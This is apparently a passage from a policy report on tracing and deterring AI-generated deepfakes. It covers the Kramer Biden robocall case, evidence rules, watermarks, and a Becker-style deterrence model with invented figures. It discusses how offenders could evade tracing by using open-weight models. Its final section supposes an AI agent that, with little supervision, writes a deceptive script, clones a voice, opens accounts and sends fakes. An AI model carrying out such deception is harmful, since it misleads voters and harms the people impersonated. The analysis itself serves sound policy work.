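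Club for Growth proposed the conditions that already apply to noncommercial calls to home landlines. According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), callers could ring each number at most three times in 30 days and would have to offer an automated opt-out. The group argues that current rules suppress political speech and that the FCC already exempts some calls about bank accounts and package deliveries. It also wants to use AI to reach voters in more languages.

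Rouzer argues in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (National Consumer Law Center, 2026) that the limit means little when so many groups could call. If 20 groups each made three calls in a month, a voter could receive 60. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) that a ruling close to the election would create "a huge opportunity for abuse".

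The petition would not have legalized Kramer's scheme. It does not ask the FCC to permit false caller ID, and it leaves in place a separate rule requiring prerecorded messages to identify the caller. But it would remove one reason to trace such calls. Recipients can currently sue for $500 or more per call made without consent, even without proving that the message deceived anyone.

The FCC did not announce a decision before the 19 October deadline for replies. On 30 October, four days before the election, the privacy group EPIC was still urging the FCC to reject the petition, and no ruling appears to have followed.

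### Forensic matches in court

Because of Kramer's admissions, the courts did not have to hear arguments over the technical evidence. The FCC could cite Pindrop's blog post because it decided the case on the written record and he raised no objection. If he had denied everything at a federal trial, the judge would probably have wanted a witness who could explain how Pindrop matched the recording to ElevenLabs.

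Federal judges decide whether to admit such testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on enough data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is, and whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it.

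Pindrop's match would have been open to challenge because the company published no error rate, and the match proving correct would not make up for that. A judge might let an expert testify that the recording was consistent with ElevenLabs' software but exclude Pindrop's figure of 99%. If a classifier did have published results, the other side could still ask how it performs on telephone audio rather than clean files.

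Some state courts instead ask mainly whether specialists generally accept a method. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a Washington judge applied that test and excluded a cellphone video that a murder defendant had enhanced with AI, because forensic video analysts had not generally accepted the technique. The case did not concern attribution, but a new method of tracing generators could fail for the same reason.

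### Watermarks, provenance data and account records

No American court appears to have published a ruling on whether a jury may hear that a watermark identified an AI user. The defense would probably argue that the watermark could have been forged or the account stolen, and might demand the decoder and secret key to test those possibilities. An AI company would resist, because anyone who obtained the decoder and key could remove or forge its watermarks.

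Courts have faced a similar conflict over software that analyzes DNA. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a defendant's experts access to the source code of TrueAllele, under conditions meant to protect its developer's secrets. A judge could order access to a watermark decoder under similar conditions.

Signed provenance data can include statements from both people and machines, and courts may treat the two differently. Courts generally restrict hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map marker that Google Earth placed automatically was not hearsay, but that a label typed by a person would have been. By the same reasoning, an AI tool's automatic record that it generated a picture should be easier to admit than a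 name that someone added to the file.

That does not make the record true. The prosecution would still have to show that the system works, and the defense could cite Golaszewski and colleagues, who showed that a forger can replace a trusted timestamp.

An AI company's account records are more familiar to judges. Federal rules let a qualified person certify ordinary business records in writing, and since 2017 they have allowed the same for electronic records and for copies verified by a hash. If ElevenLabs had kept Carpenter's finished audio, it could have certified the file and the account details without sending an engineer to testify.

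### Proposed rules for machine-generated evidence

Rule 702 applies to experts, so it is unclear whether it covers software output that a party presents without one. Suppose a prosecutor submits a printout from a watermark detector and calls only the police officer who uploaded the file. The officer can describe the upload but can't answer questions about the detector's errors.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 addresses this by applying Rule 702's reliability requirements to the output itself, if they would apply to the same conclusion from a human expert. It exempts simple scientific instruments. Critics worry that the rule would encourage parties to leave out the expert, whose cross-examination is often the best way to expose a weak method.

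The federal judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and accepted comments until 16 February 2026. It is not in force and would still need approval from further judicial bodies and the Supreme Court. Congress would then have a period in which to block it, so it could not take effect before December 2027.

The evidence committee also drafted a rule on suspected deepfakes, 901(c), but held it in reserve instead of publishing it for comment. At present, a party offering a recording usually needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is authentic. Under the draft, if the opponent presented evidence that AI had fabricated the recording, the party offering it would have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. A sponsor caught on tape ordering a fake could not trigger this higher requirement just by claiming that the tape was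 fake.

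## How much attribution would deter misuse

By the time Kramer faced a fine, a trial and a lawsuit, thousands of voters had already received his fake Biden call. Attribution would do more good if the prospect of it stopped people from commissioning fakes at all. The case for expecting this has four premises:

1. People who might commission a fake compare what they expect to gain with the penalty they expect to suffer.
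2. Better attribution makes a penalty more likely.
3. They notice that a penalty has become more likely.
4. They cannot cheaply switch to a method that investigators can't trace.

### Becker's model of expected punishment

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an economics essay first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offense if it promises more than he could get by spending his time and money on something else. The expected value of the offense to him is

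EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, Y is his gain, f is the punishment converted into money, and U is the satisfaction he gets from a given sum. The gain can include non-financial rewards, such as revenge.

For someone indifferent to risk, the formula reduces to Y − pf. If his alternatives are worth nothing to him, only a penalty above Y/p will deter him. Doubling the probability of conviction then deters him as much as doubling the penalty. Because police and courts cost money and a fine only moves it from one person to another, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few offenders and fine them enormous sums. Becker points out that this no longer holds if offenders enjoy risk, because a given percentage rise in the probability then deters them more than the same percentage rise in the penalty.

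The numbers in this example are invented. A sponsor expects to gain $50,000 from a fake that he pays a contractor to make and send. Investigators have a 0.3 chance of finding the contractor through the generation route and, independently, a 0.5 chance through the distribution route. Both routes fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so investigators find the contractor with probability 0.65. If they find the contractor, they have a 0.6 chance of naming the sponsor, and if they name the sponsor, he has a 0.5 chance of being penalized. The overall chance of a penalty is 0.65 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.195, so the penalty must exceed $50,000 / 0.195, or about $256,000, to deter him.

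| Assumption | Chance of finding the contractor | Chance of a penalty for the sponsor | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.65 | 0.195 | $256,000 |
| Open-weight model, so no generation route | 0.50 | 0.15 | $333,000 |
| Generation route always works | 1.00 | 0.30 | $167,000 |
| Contractor always leads to the sponsor | 0.65 | 0.325 | $154,000 |
| Naming the sponsor always leads to a penalty | 0.65 | 0.39 | $128,000 |

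Even if a watermark identified the contractor every time, the sponsor would still have a 70% chance of escaping a penalty, because the later links often fail. In this example, fixing either of those links would raise the chance of a penalty more than perfecting the generation route would.

Assuming that the two routes are independent also overstates how much the generation route adds. That route tends to catch careless people, who are probably careless about how they send a fake too. If it found only people whom the distribution route would have found anyway, the combined chance would be 0.5 instead of 0.65. The generation route would then strengthen the evidence in some cases without adding to deterrence.

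Under the model, the available fines also seem large enough to deter misuse. A sponsor who stood to gain $50,000 would lose money on average if he had even a 1% chance of paying a fine as large as Kramer's $6 million. But Kramer refused to pay his, and such a fine would deter a sponsor much less if he expected to do the same.

### How offenders respond to risk

Many people who make fakes do not seem to weigh the risks first. Rotondo told police that making deepfakes was fun, and Darien sent the Pikesville recording from an account that listed his own phone number as the recovery number. Becker's approach can account for such people because it requires only that some people hold back when the risk rises, not that anyone has perfect knowledge or calculates quickly. Research on ordinary crime suggests that some people do hold back.

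In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviews the research on deterrence and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. In Florida, penalties increase sharply when offenders turn 18, but Lee and McCrary found almost no sudden drop in offending at that age. Helland and Tabarrok found that California's "three strikes" law did reduce arrest rates, by about 20% among people who faced a very long sentence for their next serious offense, but the cost of imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

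Changes in policing have had clearer effects. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, street crimes such as robbery rose sharply. Fraud, which has more in common with commissioning a fake, was less affected, so findings about robbery or burglary may not fully apply to commissioned fakes.

Nagin thinks apprehension matters because people who are arrested can lose their friends, jobs and reputations whatever sentence follows. His evidence is almost all about apprehension. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US Justice Department's research agency, finds no evidence that deterrence increases when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely. If the same is true of fakes, publicly naming a sponsor could deter others even when the prosecution fails, and the last link in the illustration would matter less than the table implies.

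Attribution deters a sponsor only if the sponsor has something to lose from publicity. Kramer said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. If that was true, part of his gain depended on people eventually learning what he had done. The committees behind many AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms put their names on the ads, so better attribution would not have deterred them.

### From better evidence to more penalties

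Nagin's review also poses the most serious challenge to the idea that better attribution leads to more penalties. He thinks that police deter crime mainly as "sentinels", by being visible where someone might commit it, and that better investigations probably do little to raise the risk of being caught. Attribution is investigation after the event. The closest equivalent to a sentinel would be a voice-cloning company that requires proof of consent before it makes the clone.

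DNA databases are a counterexample, because they seem to deter crime even though they help police only after it happens. Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders*, studied a Danish reform that raised the share of charged people added to a police DNA database from 4% in May 2005 to almost 40% that October. Since the timing of a charge was largely a matter of luck, the researchers could compare similar people charged before and after the reform.

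Being in the DNA database reduced reoffending within a year by up to 42%. But the database also helps police catch reoffenders, which makes crime appear to rise. Anker and colleagues separated deterrence from detection by looking at charges that police filed too soon after the offense for a DNA match to have helped. They estimated that a 1% increase in the probability of detection reduced crime by about 2.7% over three years.

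In the illustration, adding the generation route raises the chance of a penalty from 0.15 to 0.195, an increase of 30%. If the Danish estimate applied at every level of risk, the number of fakes would fall by about half. That figure is almost certainly too optimistic, because the Danes in the study had already faced criminal charges, knew the police had their DNA, and couldn't swap it for somebody else's.

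Research on cyberattacks suggests that the probabilities also depend on how much harm the attack does. Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that attribution is a matter of degree, and that its quality depends on the investigators' resources and time and on the attacker's skill. Governments invest more in identifying an attacker when the damage is greater. Lindsay's formal model in *Tipping the Scales* similarly suggests that deterrence usually fails against minor attacks and works best against attacks on valuable targets, because their defenders are willing to pay for attribution and punishment.

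Fakes probably follow the same pattern. Kramer's call imitating the president two days before a primary drew the attention of the FCC, a state attorney general and the national press. A tenant who fakes his landlord's voice to recover a deposit would likely attract much less attention, so he may be far less likely than Kramer to be penalized, even though he is easier to find.

Rid and Buchanan also warn of "attribution fatigue". If governments keep naming attackers and nothing happens to them, attackers may stop worrying about exposure. Identifying more of them would then not increase deterrence.

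### What offenders believe about their chances

Attribution can deter only people who know it is possible. According to Carpenter, Kramer believed that spoofed calls were untraceable, although the telephone industry had been tracing them for years. If Carpenter is right, faster or more accurate tracebacks would not have stopped Kramer, but a news story about a traceback might have.

Apel's *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* finds that people have only a rough idea of the penalties the law allows but are sensitive to changes in enforcement, especially for behavior relevant to them. A political consultant is therefore more likely than a teenager to have noticed Kramer's case. A voice-cloning service can reach both by warning users, before they download a clip, that it can trace the clip to their account. India already requires a similar warning.

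Publicity can have a measurable, if temporary, effect even on state-backed groups. Rid and Buchanan write that after the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese military hacking unit in February 2013, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level until nearly 160 days after the report. But the exposure of CopyCop also taught operators what to fix. Announcing only that investigators have identified someone would probably avoid this while keeping much of the deterrent.

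### Switching to tools that leave no record

In Becker's model, offenders may switch to a different offense when the penalty for their first choice rises. For people who make fakes, the easiest switch is from a hosted service to an open-weight model.

Evidence from policing is somewhat encouraging. Nagin reports that concentrating patrols on small, high-crime areas usually reduced crime there without pushing much of it into the surrounding streets. In some studies, crime fell in those streets too. But a drug dealer who moves has to find new customers and perhaps fight over territory, while someone who wants an untraced voice model only has to download one and learn how to run it.

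In the illustration, with a penalty of $256,000, switching to an open-weight model reduces the sponsor's expected penalty from $50,000 to about $38,500. He gains by switching if it costs him less than $11,500 in equipment, time and lower quality. If the generation route always worked, his expected penalty with a hosted service would be about $77,000, and switching would be worth up to $38,500. Better tracing of hosted services therefore strengthens the incentive to leave them, and it adds almost nothing to deterrence for anyone who can switch cheaply.

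Many people, like Carpenter, will use a commercial service anyway, because they don't expect an investigation or don't know how to run a model themselves. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* similarly argues that even a removable watermark creates friction that may discourage some misuse. There seem to be no published figures on how many makers of fakes have moved to untraced tools after learning that a service could identify them, so nobody can say how much of the benefit of attribution such moves would cancel out.

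### Four kinds of offender

A local person with a grudge, such as Darien, usually makes the fake himself, so investigators who find the maker have also found the sponsor. The victim can often suggest a name. The hardest step is connecting the account to a person, because it depends on records that companies may soon delete and that local police may not have time to pursue. Detectives spent two months obtaining records in the Pikesville case, which had put a principal in danger and made national news. Few police forces would do as much for the landlord. The most helpful measures would be a quick, standard procedure for preserving and searching an AI company's records, and a watermark that identifies the user. People acting on a grudge are likely to use the most convenient tool rather than look for one without a watermark. They may also have a job and neighbors, and so a lot to lose from being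 identified, which could deter them if they stop to think.

Penalizing Kramer, a domestic political operative, proved harder than identifying him. Investigators learned who he was within weeks, but one jury acquitted him and he refused to pay what he owed. The criminal case would have been stronger if the law had clearly covered his conduct, whether or not the person imitated was a declared candidate. A more careful operative would not send instructions from an email account in his own name, so next time the hardest step may be connecting the contractor to the sponsor. The most useful tool would then be a verified record of who placed the order, kept by the company that sends the calls or messages. Loss of future work may be the most effective penalty, since the Phillips campaign alone had paid Kramer $260,000 in two months, more than ten times what the federal court awarded the voters.

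An organized fraud group can use stolen or borrowed identities for every account, so the link from account to person is weak on both routes. A watermark that correctly identified the account would often lead to a victim of identity theft. The gains are also far larger. With the probabilities in the illustration, deterring the US$26 million fraud against Arup would have taken a penalty of about $133 million.

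Reducing the gain from scams may be more realistic. Banks that can freeze a transfer within hours and police who can follow money across borders make scams less profitable even without an arrest, but at present they recover little. Americans reported nearly $18 billion in cyberfraud losses to the FBI in 2025, according to *Global Cyberscams Bilk Americans Out of Billions. Few Get Any Money Back* (Kinetz, 2026). The FBI told a congressional committee that it had returned $336 million to scam victims that year, less than 2% of the reported losses. Other agencies also returned money, but could not say how much of it had come from overseas scam compounds.

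Penalties are the weakest link in deterring a foreign state. Police cannot arrest an intelligence officer in Moscow, and sanctions have had no visible effect on Storm-1516. It is also hard to tie the operator to the sponsor. *Honing Cyber Attribution* describes how states can hide their part in cyberattacks by delegating the work to non-state agents. Watermarks help little because a state can run its own models. Confirming who pays takes intelligence sources inside the organization or access to its finances, and other governments must then be willing to impose a penalty that the state would notice.

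*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender facing several possible attackers and concludes that it should retaliate more readily against those it can most easily deter, who may not be the most aggressive. Attackers are easier to deter if their attacks are easy to attribute or if they respond strongly to a small increase in retaliation. By this reasoning, the targets in Storm-1516's case would be the news sites and influencers that take money to spread its stories. Many of them are based in countries with working courts and depend on an audience that can leave them.

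Exposure can also disrupt an operation without deterring its sponsor. Rid and Buchanan report that the hackers behind the Careto operation dismantled it within an hour of a security company's report. Two other operations, Miniduke and Icefog, disappeared after reports that did not name a suspect or even a country.

### When the harm comes before the name

Attribution rarely comes in time to help a fake's victims. The Pikesville recording went viral in about half an hour, and police arrested Darien 100 days later. New Hampshire voted two days after the robocall, and the FCC seems to have learned Kramer's name 17 days after it. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* notes that generating a fake costs less than authenticating a recording thoroughly, and that even a debunked fake can make people trust genuine recordings less.

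The attorney general's warning on the day before the vote helped New Hampshire's voters, although the office did not yet know who was responsible. A quick denial from the person in the recording, or a trustworthy detector, can also limit the damage without attribution.

Speed still matters for deterrence, mainly because delay gives companies time to delete records and criminals time to move money. It is less clear whether a swift penalty deters more than a slow one. Nagin explains that researchers have paid less attention to swiftness, partly because it is hard to measure. Anyone who owes a fine gains by paying it later, whereas someone facing prison might prefer to get it over with. If the sponsor in the illustration valued a fine due in two years at 70% of its amount, the fine needed to deter him would rise from $256,000 to about $366,000.

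### The cost of naming the wrong person

Penalizing more guilty people will also mean penalizing some innocent ones, unless the evidence improves. How certain an investigator should be depends on how bad each mistake is. If wrongly penalizing an innocent person is nine times as bad as letting a guilty one go, a penalty is justified only when the suspect is at least 90% likely to be guilty. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be for a brief account suspension, 50% is enough.

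False attribution also weakens deterrence, which depends on how much offending raises a person's risk of a penalty. For most people, the risk of being penalized without offending is close to zero. But suppose a well-known political prankster has a 0.05 chance of being blamed for somebody else's fake. Offending then raises his risk by only 0.145, and the penalty needed to deter him rises from $256,000 to about $345,000.

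Baliga and colleagues show that pursuing too much certainty can also weaken deterrence. In an invented example, a platform has 100 suspicious accounts, of which 80 are guilty. It suspends any account that is at least 75% likely to be guilty, and since it can't tell them apart, it suspends all 100. It then adopts a better test, which sorts them into two groups:

| Result of the better test | Guilty | Innocent | Chance of guilt | Suspended? |
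|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong match | 57 | 3 | 95% | Yes |
| Weak match | 23 | 17 | 57.5% | No |

The platform now suspends 57 guilty users instead of 80, which weakens deterrence, but it also suspends only three innocent users instead of 20. The old policy is better only if suspending an innocent user is less than about 1.35 times as bad as failing to suspend a guilty one. That might be true when the penalty is a temporary suspension, but it clearly isn't when the penalty is a public accusation or a criminal conviction, so in those cases the loss of deterrence is worth accepting.

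One offender can also hide behind another's reputation. In Baliga and colleagues' model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and everyone else less, so the others become more aggressive too. American authorities say Russia's GRU used North Korean network addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was a believable culprit because of its earlier hacks. Storm-1516's notoriety may similarly divert suspicion from a domestic sponsor whose fake happens to serve Russian interests.

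Mistaken attribution can have serious consequences. In 1998 the US Defense Department discovered intrusions into military networks and initially blamed Iraq. It sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. Baliga and colleagues recount that the hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

A forger has more to gain from framing someone when courts and the public trust the evidence. If a watermark were enough to end a politician's career, copying her watermark onto a fake would be worth considerable effort. Searching every account also produces false matches, and identity checks take away users' anonymity. Both mostly harm people who never made a deceptive fake.

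### More fakes, fewer contractors and AI agents

Better and cheaper generators let one person produce many more fakes, which increases that person's risk of exposure. If each fake independently carries a 0.195 chance of a penalty, someone who makes ten has about an 89% chance of at least one penalty. A series of fakes also gives investigators more material to compare, which is how DFRLab linked the Armenian websites.

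But the gains increase as well. If each of the ten fakes brings in $50,000 and the sponsor faces only one penalty for all of them, that penalty has to exceed about $565,000 to deter him, even though he will probably incur it. If the law penalizes each fake separately, as the FCC did with Kramer's calls, the threshold stays at $256,000 per fake. Investigators may also have less time for each case, which would lower the 0.195 chance of a penalty for each fake.

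Cheaper tools also make it less necessary to hire someone. A sponsor who can clone a voice himself does not need a contractor like Carpenter, who might keep the emails, get scared and call a reporter. But he loses the protection of having someone else's name on the account. In the illustration, a sponsor who does everything himself with an open-weight model faces a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of a penalty, because he is the sender investigators are trying to find. That is higher than the 0.195 he faced with a contractor who used a hosted service. Working alone is safer for him only if it also lowers investigators' success rate in tracing the distribution route below 0.39.

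An AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, could give the sponsor some of the advantages of both arrangements. He might tell it to turn voters against the mayor and leave it to write the script, clone the voice, open accounts and send the messages. None of the cases described so far is known to have involved an AI agent, so the effect of using one on attribution can only be inferred.

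If the agent runs on a company's servers, the company may have the sponsor's instructions, the finished fake and a log of every message sent. These records would be better evidence than the emails between Kramer and Carpenter, because investigators could use a single warrant to connect the sponsor to both the creation and the distribution of the fake. If the agent runs on the sponsor's own computer, investigators would have to find and search that computer before the sponsor erased it.

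Even a complete log might not settle who is to blame. A sponsor who asked only for an effective campaign could argue that he never ordered a fake and didn't know the agent had made one. Prosecutors who have to prove intent would need to show that he expected the deception, or that he saw the fake and let the agent send it.
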